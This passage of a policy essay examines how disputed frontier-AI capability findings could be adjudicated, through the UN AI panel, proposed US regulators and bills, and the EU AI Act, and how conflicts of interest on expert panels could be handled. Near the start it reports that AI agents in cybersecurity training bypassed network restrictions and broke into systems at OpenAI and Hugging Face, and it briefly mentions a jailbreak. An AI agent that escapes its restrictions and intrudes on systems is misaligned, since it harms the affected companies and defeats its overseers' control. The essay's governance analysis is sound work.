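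The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI wrote its preliminary report in about three months and released it on 1 July 2026. Its first comprehensive report will follow in 2027, according to a press release from the panel (Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, 2026). In the preliminary report, the panel concluded that developers still set their own risk thresholds without standardised evaluation or outside verification, and that government experts mostly see the test data that developers choose to share (Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, 2026). It also held that evaluators should test the deployed system, with its tools, environment and users, rather than the model alone. On that view, the two ARC-AGI-3 scores for GPT-6.2 Astra are for two different systems.

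A disclaimer in the report describes a "broad consensus" and adds that no member has to endorse every point. Members affirm their "broad, but not unilateral, agreement", presumably meaning "not unanimous". Readers can't tell from this who disagreed with what. The experts who reviewed NIST's process each signed a separate report, so readers can learn much more about who held which view.

In September the panel came closer to assessing a single case. Between May and July, AI agents that OpenAI was training and testing on cybersecurity had bypassed network restrictions and broken into systems at OpenAI and at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The panel's *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control* draws on the two companies' disclosures, an investigation by the testing organisation METR, and wider research. It gives no probability for a severe loss of control and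 makes no recommendations. However, according to its press release, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), the panel concluded that stopping these agents did not guarantee that people could control more capable ones. The UN had no power to review or approve these findings.

In *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior*, Tucker, Dignum and Ericson (2026) objected to the case the panel chose for its brief and to how the brief framed it. They argued that the agents did what OpenAI had built them to do, and that the panel treated a company's poor security and oversight as a puzzle about the model. The panel had, however, acknowledged that people overlooked basic cybersecurity practices. They also criticized the brief for noting that some experts find human extinction plausible while others dismiss it, then using the lack of any reliable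 estimate to justify concern. The critics did identify a gap in the procedure, since the panel chose the question itself and nobody who disagreed with that choice had a right to argue for another before the brief came out.

In *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*, published by the Council on Foreign Relations, Tony Oweke, a former AI negotiator for a bloc of developing countries, argues that scientific assessment bodies need both political legitimacy and scientific credibility, and lose authority when they fail to balance the two. The IPCC gains political legitimacy by giving governments a say over its summaries. The UN's AI panel is more independent, and the United States, where most of the leading AI developers are based, voted against appointing its members.

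### Using these methods in a dispute over one model

An adjudicator would gain most from an agreed test method. Much of the work of writing a good question, such as deciding how to count refusals, is the same in every dispute. A standard could settle those points before anyone knows which side they will favour. AEF-1, an existing standard for outside evaluations, could supply some of the ground rules. But a standard shouldn't fix the harness for years. One written before OpenAI changed its settings for ARC-AGI-3 would have kept the settings that produced the lower score. A safer standard would require one common set-up for comparison and let either side propose a stronger one, as long as the panel reports both results.

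The IPCC rates the amount of evidence separately from the agreement within it, and doing the same would have helped with Fable 5. Anthropic's retests all pointed the same way, but they covered only a few easy tasks. A panel could have reported high agreement but limited evidence that Amazon's technique added nothing to existing tools, and officials would have known that harder tests might change the answer. If the panel used words such as "likely", it should print the probabilities they stand for next to them.

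Members who disagree should also sign their own reasons, as the NIST reviewers did. The next panel can learn what to try from a minority report stating that the tests were too easy, but not from a note that "some experts disagree."

None of this would turn an assessment body into an adjudicator. The UN panel released its first report the day after the export controls on Fable 5 ended, and the 2026 edition of the International AI Safety Report came out four months before Fable 5 did. Faster reports wouldn't be enough, because these bodies answer general questions. A well-supported finding that leading models are getting better at discovering software flaws would not show whether the request "fix this code" gave Fable 5's users the abilities of Mythos 5.

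Assessment bodies also rely on evidence that others release. The UN panel produced its brief quickly, within about two months of the OpenAI incident, but it depended on the companies' disclosures and METR's investigation. To rule on a disputed model, a body needs the right to test it, a deadline, and a duty to hear the developer and its critics. Proposals for permanent bodies come closer to this, including the industry-funded standards body that Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind has suggested and the EU's scientific panel, which can alert regulators to a particular model.

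## Standing examiners proposed for AI

The United States has no permanent body whose legal duty is to examine AI models before their release. *Check Before Launch*, a paper from the think tank Third Way, says that developers submit models for testing voluntarily and that the White House in practice decides which ones are released, through executive orders and export controls. Since June 2026, companies, researchers and members of Congress have proposed several permanent bodies to replace this arrangement, and the European Union already has one. Most of the plans give some detail about who would test the models, but are much vaguer about who would decide if a developer thought the testers were wrong or an outsider thought they had missed something.

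### FINRA, the brokers' own regulator

Several plans copy the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private non-profit organisation that writes and enforces rules for American brokerage firms. FINRA is a self-regulatory organisation, which means that the industry pays for it and runs part of it, firms have to join, and a government agency supervises it. That agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), can add to FINRA's rules or delete them. *Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI* (Thomas, 2026) points out that Congress has used the same form for futures trading, the electricity grid and horse racing.

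When a member firm denies a charge by FINRA's enforcement staff, a hearing panel decides the case, usually with a professional hearing officer and two people from the industry. The firm can appeal to a council within FINRA, then to the SEC, and then to a federal appeals court. In a preliminary ruling in Alpine Securities v. FINRA (2024), an appeals court barred FINRA from expelling Alpine until the SEC had reviewed the decision. A private AI body that kept a model off the market before any government official had reviewed the case might face the same objection.

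Appeals only matter once FINRA has accused somebody, and critics say it accuses too few. Kahn (2026) reports in *A FINRA for AI?* that FINRA gained the power to label high-risk firms "restricted" but didn't apply the label to any firm in the first year. SLCG Economic Consulting thought at least 13 firms deserved it. SLCG has some interest in finding fault because it works for law firms that bring securities cases, but it used public records. Brad Bennett, FINRA's former head of enforcement, has said that some larger firms find it cheaper to pay an occasional fine of several million dollars than to comply. Even an excellent appeals procedure at an AI body could likewise go unused if its examiners never found against anyone.

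### Google's and Hassabis's versions

Mark Thomas, a Harvard law graduate who has worked at the White House budget office, proposed a FINRA for AI in April 2026. Google adopted the structure in June and called it a "FARO". On 14 July, Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, published his own version.

Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* describes how the proposed body would work. Leading developers would at first share their models voluntarily, up to 30 days before release, and the body would test them for dangerous abilities in hacking, biology and deception. Once the tests had been shown to work, every model, including those from other countries, would have to pass them before being deployed in the United States. A majority of the board would be independent, and Hassabis would like it to include winners of the Turing Award, computing's highest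 honour. He told Axios he hoped the body would be running before the end of the year.

As long as the tests are voluntary, the body can't really rule on anything, because a developer that dislikes one result could withhold its next model. According to Kahn, Yoshua Bengio understood the practical case for starting with volunteers but wanted a precise plan for making the system mandatory, as well as independent audits of whether companies had met the standards.

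Hassabis's body would also decide which models count as "frontier" and therefore need testing, using benchmarks that it would update as models improved. Companies near the line would have good reason to dispute their scores. Thomas avoids such disputes at first by covering any developer with a model trained on at least 10²⁶ operations, a threshold that requires no panel to interpret. He accepts that this measures the size of the training run and not ability, and would eventually replace it with a capability test. He gives that decision to the government supervisor, because existing members would want to draw the boundary to suit themselves.

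### Thomas's ladder of appeals

Thomas's late July proposal describes what would happen if a developer contested a finding, which none of the other proposals did at the time. Under his design, every frontier model, including one that only the developer's staff will use, has to pass a set of safety evaluations. Technical staff design the tests, and separate enforcement staff run them and audit the developer. If the enforcement staff find a possible violation and the developer disagrees, the two sides first try to agree on a remedy. The rare cases they can't settle go to formal adjudication, and the developer can appeal the decision to the organisation's board, then the government supervisor, then a federal court. Thomas would build the supervisor around CAISI, which he would separate from NIST but keep in the Commerce Department.

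Starting with a settlement makes sense for many capability disputes. If the developer says that the examiners used a poor harness, rerunning the tests with a better one is easier than holding a hearing. The appeals are less well suited to technical questions. Thomas wants board members with judgement and political skill, and compares them to activist investors rather than eminent academics. Such people may be very good at judging whether a company behaved badly, but they have no special ability to decide whether 50 successes in 200 attempts prove that a model can break into company networks, and a federal judge is even less qualified to do so. A mixed panel like the NRC's could hear the case first, and later stages could overturn its technical findings only for a clear mistake.

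The supervisor's place in the ladder also weakens the independence Thomas hopes to get from the board. He argues that the president can now remove the heads of independent agencies at will, so protection from politics must come from a private board that alone can dismiss its members. But a developer that won before the board could still face the supervisor, which can also enforce the rules directly. If Commerce had been the supervisor in June and had wanted Fable 5 withdrawn, a favourable ruling from the board might not have prevented it.

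The ladder also doesn't help anyone who thinks the examiners have been too lenient, because it begins only when staff find against a developer. A company that discovered a jailbreak, as Amazon did, could report it, but if the examiners dismissed the report, the company could only complain to the supervisor. Thomas expects rival developers to press for enforcement against one another, and he would let the supervisor punish the organisation for neglecting its duties. Those incentives may help, but they don't give anyone a right to a ruling. A public advocate, of the kind that would help a binding panel, could fill this gap by appealing decisions in a developer's favour.

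### Separating standards, test equipment and evaluation

A body that writes the standard for a dangerous ability, builds the test and runs it has little reason to find out whether the test is any good. In *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, published by the Council on Foreign Relations, Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy propose splitting these jobs between organisations. Vinh Nguyen was the chief AI officer of the National Security Agency, and Elham Tabassi was NIST's chief AI adviser.

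In their plan, a neutral organisation without industry money would define what "safe" and "tested" mean. Companies would pay for and help build shared testing software, perhaps through MLCommons, an industry engineering group, so that results from different evaluators were comparable. Institutions with a record of serving the public would do the evaluations. They suggest pairing the RAND Corporation, which has experience with classified research, with a civil liberties group such as the Center for Democracy & Technology.

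The main advantage in a dispute is that a developer could challenge one part without reopening everything. A complaint that the software dropped a model's private reasoning would go to the engineers, and a complaint that the test measured the wrong skill would go to the people who wrote the standard. The evaluators would have no stake in defending the software or the standard. But the plan doesn't name anyone to rule if RAND and its partner disagreed about a model, and organisations chosen for their different outlooks probably would disagree at times.

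Nguyen and colleagues also want the body to certify a developer's processes and continuous monitoring instead of issuing "snapshots", meaning the result of one benchmark for one model on one date. This is sensible for routine supervision, because models change quickly and the science of testing them is immature. But it wouldn't settle a case like Fable 5, where the officials and Anthropic needed a snapshot of what a particular version could do that week. A certificate that the company monitored its models well wouldn't have shown this.

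### The White House proposal

Three days after Hassabis published his plan, Bloomberg reported that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop a proposal for a FINRA-style AI regulator. The regulator would report to the SEC, and the White House chief of staff, Susie Wiles, was reviewing the proposal. Thomas doubted that the SEC was the right supervisor, since it knows how to oversee self-regulatory organisations but has neither the expertise nor the security clearances to assess hacking or biological threats. According to Kahn, David Sacks thought the idea had merit and was better than direct government regulation of frontier AI.

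The administration has since turned to something simpler. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that in early December the administration's AI task force, the SI Force, gave frontier developers until 31 December to hire external safety auditors. Auditors don't rule on what a model can do, though. Thomas thinks a full self-regulatory organisation needs an act of Congress, but suggests that the president could start a voluntary one under the Defense Production Act, with protection from antitrust law, and make federal purchases depend on following its standards.

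### Anthropic's plan and OpenAI's plan

The two companies whose models the government restricted in 2026 disagreed on whether an examiner should be able to stop a release. Anthropic published its framework on 10 June, two days before the order on Fable 5. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026) reports that the framework proposed testing modeled on the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), with the government able to block or reverse the deployment of a model that failed. According to Axios' *AI godfathers converge on regulations*, Dario Amodei wanted a federal agency to have this power from the first day, whereas Hassabis would begin with volunteers. Anthropic's objection to the June order was consistent with its proposal, which called for the government to test a model before blocking it.

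Anthropic's later position is harder to reconcile with that. In October, Politico published a leaked draft bill that the company had been circulating to lawmakers. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, argued that the draft was much weaker than the leading bill in Congress and arguably made it harder to stop a dangerous release than under existing law. His article is an opinion piece, but it also reports that AI safety advocates widely criticised the draft.

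An FAA for AI should probably be paired with a separate body that hears appeals, as the FAA itself is. When the FAA suspends or revokes the certificate of a pilot or an airline, the holder can appeal to a separate agency, the National Transportation Safety Board, and then to a federal court. In an emergency the FAA's order takes effect at once, and the board has 60 days to decide. The president appoints the board's members and the Senate confirms them. Appointing an AI panel the same way would also meet the constitutional objection to making its rulings binding.

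OpenAI's blueprint, published on 2 June, would make CAISI the main federal evaluator. Once CAISI had enough staff and expertise, the most capable models would have to go through its evaluation before public release. CAISI would assess a model's abilities, its safeguards and the remaining risk, and recommend changes, but it could not approve or block anything. The developer would decide whether to release the model, publish CAISI's findings and explain how it had responded. If CAISI missed a deadline set by law, the developer could release the model without penalty. Private assessors certified by CAISI would also examine the most advanced developers from time to time.

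So if OpenAI and CAISI disagreed about what a model could do, OpenAI's view would prevail. The public would at least see both views, as it does when the FDA overrules its advisers. Khan, of the Institute for Security and Technology, thinks this is workable for most of the framework but not for the worst risks, because neither publicity nor a later lawsuit can undo a catastrophe. She also objects that the system would constrain companies least when CAISI was busiest. She would either fund CAISI properly or replace the automatic permission with a limited extension of the deadline. CAISI would formally write the test methods, but it would develop them with the companies it was measuring and use measurements they supplied. Khan thinks this would give the industry more lasting influence than the statute itself.

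Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has also proposed an international forum, modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, to certify countries and companies. Its certification might carry weight with governments that wouldn't trust an American regulator.

### The three bills in Congress

By 4 December 2026, members of Congress had proposed three substantial bills on frontier AI. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, require evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. None would override stronger state laws. The bills differ mainly in who tests the models and what happens when nobody has reached a decision.

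The FRONTIER Act is the oldest of these proposals. Jay Obernolte, a Republican, introduced it in the House on 23 July with five cosponsors, including the Democrat Lori Trahan, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). Trahan has since revised it, and Obernolte hasn't formally joined the new version. Both versions rely on independent verification organisations, which are private assessors that the government would license to check a developer's safety practices.

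The Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* explains how the July version would have used verifiers. A developer with over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI development spending over three years would have to retain a verifier, which could see its unredacted records at any time. The verifier would judge whether the company had reduced catastrophic risk to an acceptable level. If it decided that a model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have 72 hours to refer the matter to the Commerce Secretary. Only the Secretary could order restrictions on the model, and the developer could contest the order at a hearing and then in court. A separate auditor would check each year whether the company had followed its own safety framework.

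The summary defines catastrophic risk partly in terms of help "not otherwise publicly available" with a weapon that contributes to at least 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. That makes comparison with existing tools part of the law. In the Fable 5 dispute, Anthropic's tests on other models would have been directly relevant, and the Secretary would have had to explain why they weren't enough. The definition of acceptable risk is much less helpful. It requires the company's precautions to be good enough that the model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. A private verifier would have to decide, for example, how large a speedup in medical research would justify some chance of a deadly attack, and two competent verifiers could agree on every test result and still reach different answers.

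Supporters see the lack of detailed tests in the bill as a strength. King, a researcher at the Foundation for American Innovation, likes that it leaves technical standards out of the law so that methods can change. Fathom, an organisation that promotes independent verification, argues that competing verifiers would improve their methods and that the government could revoke the licence of one whose work was poor. But competition could also make it easier for developers to avoid an unwelcome finding. The developer hires the verifier, and the summary describes no way to contest a verifier's judgement before it reaches the Secretary, so a dissatisfied company might hire a different one. The July bill would have required the Government Accountability Office, Congress's watchdog, to report every year on whether verifiers were still independent of the industry. A stronger protection would be to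 keep the first verifier's finding in force until the government had resolved the disagreement.

Senator Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, introduced the MONITOR Act on 3 December, according to Targeted News Service. In September, he had praised the idea of putting truly independent monitors inside AI companies, in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* (Schiff, 2026). His bill also uses verification organisations, but it would require developers to get the regulator's approval before releasing an advanced model. Hashim and colleagues call this a full licensing regime, which would in effect put the Trump administration's current practice into law.

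This difference would matter most after an inconclusive test. Suppose testers could not tell whether a model could run a cyberattack without help, which is roughly what happened with GPT-5.3-Codex. Under the July version of FRONTIER, the developer could release the model unless the Secretary found an imminent catastrophic risk. Under MONITOR, the developer could not release it until the regulator was satisfied. The same evidence would lead to opposite results because each bill favours a different side by default.

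The third bill, the SAFE AI Act, is a discussion draft from two Democrats, Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer, and a Republican, Celeste Maloy. Their outline, released on 19 November, promises safety requirements, civil penalties, emergency powers and "strong government oversight and due process" (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). Government evaluators would work inside the companies and test models before they were released or used internally. The models would have to meet government standards, and the Commerce Secretary could block one that seemed unacceptably dangerous. CAISI could also limit how fast a company's models gained new abilities. Hashim and colleagues consider it the strongest of the three bills, but most of its measures would take 18 months to come into effect.

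Evaluators who worked inside Anthropic would probably have known far more about Fable 5 than the officials who restricted it. But the bill gives one department control of the standards and the tests, as well as the power to block. If the developer thought the evaluators were mistaken, the head of the evaluators' own department would decide, as happens with the FDA's device disputes. The promise of due process could fix this if the final text sent technical disagreements to someone else.

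### When two examiners disagree

*Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, a blueprint from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, is the only one of the American plans that deals directly with testers who contradict each other. The government would do all the examinations at first, because no healthy market in private verifiers exists yet. In a second phase, each developer would have two examiners in every area of risk, one from the government and one private verifier that the developer chose. In a third phase, both could be private, but the government would assign one of them. The phases would advance separately for each risk, so the government might still be testing biological abilities itself after it had handed over the testing of hacking abilities.

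Any marked difference between the two assessments would prompt a review and possibly a special examination of the company. The government would permanently keep the job of ruling on such differences. A verifier that acted in bad faith could lose its accreditation.

Two examiners would reveal many disagreements that one would miss. For example, the two ARC-AGI-3 scores for GPT-6.2 Astra would have led people to ask about harnesses immediately. But in the second phase, the government would rule on disagreements between its own examiner and someone else's. It would not be outside the disagreement until the third phase, and even then it would have picked one of the two examiners. ARI could solve this by sending second-phase disagreements to a panel that had no part in the original tests.

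ARI's interim rule is the reverse of OpenAI's. If people dispute whether a precaution is adequate, the developer should stop further development or deployment until the dispute is resolved. That gives the developer a strong reason to cooperate quickly, but it also lets one stubborn examiner block a product for as long as the dispute lasts. A short deadline for the ruling would limit the delay. Without one, the developer might accept an unnecessary restriction just to get its model released.

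### The European Union's procedure

The EU's AI Act is already law, and it places extra duties on companies whose general-purpose models have "systemic risk". They must evaluate these models, reduce the risks and report serious incidents. The category is meant for models whose abilities match or exceed those of the most advanced ones. Since that is hard to measure, the Act presumes a model qualifies if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the threshold in the July FRONTIER bill.

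The developer, which the Act calls the provider, has two weeks to notify the European Commission once a model reaches the limit or the provider knows that it will. The provider can argue that, exceptionally, the model presents no systemic risk because of its particular characteristics. It must prove this to the Commission, which decides. The Commission can also designate a model below the limit as presenting systemic risk. The provider of a designated model must wait six months before asking for a reassessment.

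The independent experts who led the drafting of the EU's voluntary code for such models had assumed the duties would apply to about 5 to 15 companies. But in a statement published with the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* of the code, they wrote that hundreds of models might pass the limit within a few years. They asked the Commission to consider raising the limit, using measures other than computing power, and giving providers a "rapid and reliable" way to contest the presumption. A capability panel could handle these challenges well, since they would be about whether a model matches the best ones available, which the panel could test by comparing them side by side.

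Under the code, the provider makes most of the initial judgements. It defines its own levels of risk, tests the model, decides whether the risk is acceptable and reports to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models. The provider should take into account the software around the model and the computing power available when people use it, so it couldn't fairly rely on a test in a much weaker setup than its own product.

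The Act also creates a scientific panel of independent experts, who can challenge those judgements. If the panel suspects that a model poses a concrete risk across the EU, or that it belongs in the systemic-risk category, it can send the AI Office a "qualified alert" with its reasons. The panel can do this on its own initiative, unlike an FDA committee, which has to wait for the agency to call it, but it can't require the Commission to agree or even to investigate.

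If the Commission investigates, it can demand documents and run its own evaluation of the model, with access to the source code if necessary. It can appoint outside experts for the evaluation, including members of the scientific panel. Someone who had voted for the alert would be a poor choice, as the WTO's beef dispute showed. The Commission can then require the provider to reduce the risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. The provider can challenge the decision in the EU's courts, which usually leave complex technical judgements to the Commission unless it has made an obvious mistake.

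The Commission has had the power to enforce these duties only since August 2026, so contested cases have had little time to test the procedure. On paper it is more complete than the American plans, because it has independent experts who can issue warnings and an official with the power to obtain evidence. But the Commission both investigates the provider and rules on the result, so the EU has no neutral adjudicator either.

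The table compares the plans. "General law" means a developer could normally challenge a federal agency's order in court even if the plan provided no special appeal.

| Plan or law | Who tests | Who rules on a disputed finding | Who can review the ruling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hassabis's standards body | The body, with government laboratories on national security | Not specified | Not specified |
| Thomas's self-regulatory organisation | Its enforcement staff | Its adjudicators, then its board | The supervising agency, then a federal court |
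| Nguyen and colleagues' divided system | Research and public-interest institutions | Not specified | Not specified |
| Anthropic's June framework | A federal testing system | The federal agency | Federal courts, under general law |
| OpenAI's blueprint | CAISI, and private assessors it certifies | Nobody; the developer decides whether to release | Nobody before release; courts can hear claims for harm afterwards |
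| FRONTIER Act, July version | Licensed private verifiers | The Commerce Secretary, if the verifier reports an imminent risk | An administrative hearing, then federal courts |
| MONITOR Act | Private verifiers | The new regulator, which must approve a release | Federal courts, under general law |
| SAFE AI Act | Government evaluators inside the companies | The Commerce Secretary | Federal courts, under general law |
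| ARI's blueprint | Government examiners, later with private verifiers | The government regulator | Federal courts |
| EU AI Act | The provider; the Commission can run its own tests | The Commission | The EU's courts |

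## Choosing the members

A panel that rules on disputed capabilities needs members and testing staff who know how to draw out a frontier model's full ability and how a test can mislead. Many people with this knowledge work for developers or own shares in them. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, warn that excluding all shareholders could leave too few qualified people, while including them without safeguards creates obvious conflicts of interest.

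An expert's past employer can also be a problem. In April 2026 Collin Burns, a former Anthropic and OpenAI researcher, lost the top job at CAISI. In an August letter to the Commerce Secretary, the congressman Ro Khanna (2026) wrote that Burns was out after four days, and that many people blamed the administration's hostility towards Anthropic. The Daily Signal's *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* (2026) reports the department's account that Burns was still being onboarded when it decided to choose someone else. It chose Chris Fall, a former Energy Department science official, who resigned in July. If the explanation in Khanna's letter is right, officials who wouldn't let a former Anthropic researcher run their own testing centre would be unlikely to trust one to rule on an Anthropic model.

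### Rules on conflicts of interest

Most of the rules that Brundage and colleagues propose for auditors would also suit an adjudicator. The lead auditor may not own shares in the company under audit, and must disclose indirect holdings, such as shares in a fund that invests in it. Other people on the audit may keep their shares if they disclose them. Anyone moving from an auditor to a developer, or the reverse, should go through a waiting period first. If that would exclude too many people, a recent employee of the developer could still do a narrow technical job as a subcontractor. The lead auditor might then be only a front for the subcontractor, so the paper suggests that lead auditors sign their findings, a practice that has improved results in financial auditing.

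The lighter rule for everyone except the lead is risky in a capability dispute. The ARC-AGI-3 scores showed that a technician who chooses the harness can influence the result more than the person who signs the report. An adjudicator should apply the ban on owning shares to anyone who designs or runs its tests.

The US National Academies, private institutions whose expert committees advise the government, have a stricter rule for committees that produce findings. Their *Confidential Conflict of Interest and Disclosure Form* bars anyone with a current financial interest that the committee's work could directly and predictably affect. The rule also covers the interests of a spouse, partner or dependent child. It exempts diversified funds and any asset worth less than $15,000, but a current job or paid consulting role at an affected company counts, however small the pay. Members must disclose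 ties that ended within the past five years and public positions they have taken on the subject, but these don't automatically bar them from serving.

The National Academies can make an exception when they can't find anyone equally qualified without a conflict. They have to publish each exception, as they did in *Effects of Human-Caused Greenhouse Gas Emissions on U.S. Climate, Health, and Welfare* (2025). Two members of that committee owned shares in Chevron, and one of them also owned shares in Shell and the engine maker Cummins. The report names both men and explains why the committee needed people with experience in their industries.

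The Project On Government Oversight (POGO), a watchdog group, argued in 2021 that these rules were too weak. It had investigated a 14-member Academies committee that advised Congress not to make drug companies repay the cost of medicine wasted in oversized vials. Two members had disclosed "unavoidable" conflicts. At least seven others had current or past ties to drug companies that the committee's report didn't mention, and one of them was working as an expert witness for Merck at $875 an hour while he served. POGO wanted to abolish the $15,000 allowance and disqualify anyone with a relevant tie in the previous ten years. The Academies' current form, revised in January 2025, includes neither change.

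The National Academies' *Policy on Committee Composition and Balance and Conflicts of Interest* (2003), which later rules have replaced, treated strong opinions as a bias that a committee could balance by appointing people with different views. It excluded people for their opinions only if they seemed unwilling to consider contrary evidence. It also barred people from committees whose main purpose was to evaluate their own work or their employer's. An AI body should adopt this rule and extend it to former employees, because someone who helped build a model's safeguards shouldn't rule on whether they work.

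### Financial ties and votes at the FDA

These rules assume that people with financial ties tend to judge differently from people without them. The FDA's drug committees provide unusually good evidence on this, because members disclose their ties and vote in public.

Lurie and colleagues (2006), in *Financial Conflict of Interest Disclosure*, read the transcripts of 221 FDA advisory committee meetings from 2001 to 2004. Lurie then worked for Public Citizen, which had threatened to sue the FDA for fuller disclosure. At 73% of the meetings, at least one member or voting consultant disclosed a financial conflict, but members stood aside only about 1% of the time. When the researchers recounted the votes on particular drugs without the people who had financial ties, the margin became less favourable to the drug at 31 meetings and more favourable at 8, but the outcome never changed.

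People with any tie were about 10% more likely to vote for the drug than colleagues at the same meeting without one. Surprisingly, the link was clearest for people with ties to competitors of the sponsor, the company whose drug the committee was considering. They were 20% more likely to support the drug. Only 11 meetings could be used to measure the effect of ties to the sponsor itself, too few to establish anything. One possible explanation is that people who work with any drug company tend to think well of the industry.

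Ties can matter more at a particular meeting. In 2005, outside the study's sample, FDA advisers voted on whether three painkillers should stay on the market. Advisers who had taken consulting fees from the drugs' makers cast 93% of their votes in favor, compared with 56% for advisers without conflicts. Without the votes of the advisers who had taken fees, the panel would have voted against two of the three drugs.

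*Revisiting financial conflicts of interest in FDA advisory committees* (Pham-Kanter, 2014) is a larger study that was better able to separate the kinds of tie. It analysed 15,739 votes by 1,379 members at 379 meetings between 1997 and 2011. The odds of voting for the sponsor were 1.49 times as high for members with ties only to the sponsor as for members with no ties, and 4.97 times as high for members who sat on an advisory board for the sponsor alone. If members with no ties voted for the sponsor 60% of the time, these ratios would imply rates of about 69% and 88%. Members with ties to both the sponsor and its competitors did not vote measurably differently from members with no ties.

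The Milbank Quarterly's *How Do Financial Conflicts of Interest Affect Voting in FDA Advisory Committees?* adds that members who owned part of the sponsor, or gave paid talks for it alone, were more likely to vote in its favour. Those who had received honoraria from both sides were less likely to support the sponsor than members with no ties.

None of this proves that money changed anyone's vote, since a company may invite doctors onto its advisory board because they already like its drug. The tie still predicts the vote, which matters more than the cause to someone choosing a panel. But if an adviser already liked the drug, making them give up the fee might not change their mind.

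Strict exclusion can also reduce a body's expertise. Cooper and Golec (2019), in *Conflicts of Interest on Committees of Experts*, found that after a law in effect excluded members with conflicts, the average expertise of FDA committees fell sharply and votes for approval rose. They also found that expertise explained votes better than financial ties did. A review of 18 studies, *Conflicts of Interest in United States Food and Drug Administration Advisory Committees* (2026), calls the evidence on members' votes mixed. The evidence on members of the public who speak at the meetings is much more consistent. Speakers with ties had three to six times the odds of giving favourable testimony. An AI body should therefore make witnesses disclose their ties too.

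Members can also have financial ties through an organisation they belong to or work for. *Prevalence of ties to industry-funded organizations among patient and consumer representatives* (Kanter and Mankowitz, 2026) examined 234 FDA meetings from 2013 to 2022. At 38% of the meetings, a patient or consumer representative was active in an advocacy group that took money from drug companies, and at 11% the group had money from the sponsor. The representatives often didn't disclose their role in the group. An AI panel could have the same problem if a public-interest member's employer depends on a donor with a large stake in a developer, so members should state on their disclosure forms who funds their employer.

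On this evidence, a panel should exclude employees, shareholders and paid advisers of the developer whose model is in dispute. Someone who has consulted for several rival developers is a safer choice, but the FDA results may not fully apply to AI. A ruling that one model has crossed a threshold could affect how a regulator treats every similar model, so a person with ties to several developers might favour all of them. The government is often a party to these disputes too, so its employees and contractors need equivalent rules.

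### Recusal, selling shares and waiting periods

A permanent panel can't choose new members for each case. The National Academies' *Policy on Composition and Balance and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) lets people with financial interests join the Academies' standing oversight boards but bars them from decisions that could affect those interests, a practice called recusal. On an AI panel, recusal would have to cover interests in investors such as Amazon and Microsoft as well as in developers, so a member with a few technology shares might have to sit out half the cases. Full-time members should sell all such shares before they start.

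Brundage and colleagues point out that many developers are still private companies, whose former employees can't easily sell their shares at short notice. A former employee who still holds shares could serve part-time, but should stay off cases about that company and its close rivals, because a ruling against a rival might make the shares more valuable.

Recusal can also remove the one person who understands the subject. Lurie and colleagues describe a meeting with no cardiologist present to discuss a diabetes drug's effects on the heart, partly because the committee's only cardiologist had a conflict of interest. An AI body should have at least two or three people in each speciality.

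POGO's ten-year rule would be unworkable for AI, because it would exclude everyone who has ever worked at Anthropic, which was founded in 2021. A wait of one or two years would be more realistic, with a permanent ban on ruling on any model the person helped build. The wait after leaving the panel may matter more, since a member who hopes for a job at a developer has a reason to please it while still on the panel. The Academies' 2003 policy counted a pending job application as a conflict, but not the possibility of applying. A panel dealing with a handful of rich companies should go further and ban members from working for any party to their cases for at least a year after they leave.

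### Scientists, investigators and specialists

For the board of an organisation, Hassabis prefers Turing Award winners, and Thomas prefers people skilled at "adversarial oversight", the supervision of companies that may resist it. The same choice arises for the panel that hears cases. Eminent scientists bring authority and can tell when a conclusion goes beyond the data, but they may not have tested a model for years, and they usually have little experience of investigating companies with lawyers. An experienced investigator is more likely to ask whether the developer supplied the same model that it sells, or why the government tested only one set-up.

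A mixed panel like the NRC's can have both. Besides someone to run the hearings, it needs a person who has recently built tests for frontier models, a statistician and at least one specialist in the disputed ability. The specialist is needed because a person can be skilled at testing models without knowing whether a laboratory plan would work or whether a simulated company network resembles a real one. Brundage and colleagues likewise want deep subject expertise for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. The specialist's seat should change with the case, since a biologist would be of little use in one like Fable 5.

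Some cases would also require members with security clearance. Thomas notes that foreign nationals can't get the American clearances needed for sensitive cyber or biological testing, which rules out many capable researchers. Requiring clearance also lets the government quietly veto members, even in disputes to which it is a party. The body could reduce these problems by getting several people in each speciality cleared in advance and using uncleared members whenever the evidence allows. The Fable 5 dispute might have involved little secret evidence if, as Anthropic maintained, the flaws were already public.

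### Filling the seats

Full-time members would have no other employer to please and would learn from each case. However, their technical skills would become outdated, and the companies would soon know how each member tended to vote. Part-time members on a roster could keep working in the field, but that work is the main source of conflicts of interest. The body could combine the two by having a few full-time members and drawing specialists by lot from a roster for each case.

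A lottery stops anyone from choosing panel members to get a particular result, but it doesn't remove bias from the roster. Choosing people for the roster therefore matters as much as the draw. If 10 of the 40 people on a roster lean towards developers, they will form a majority on about 9% of five-member panels and 15% of three-member ones.

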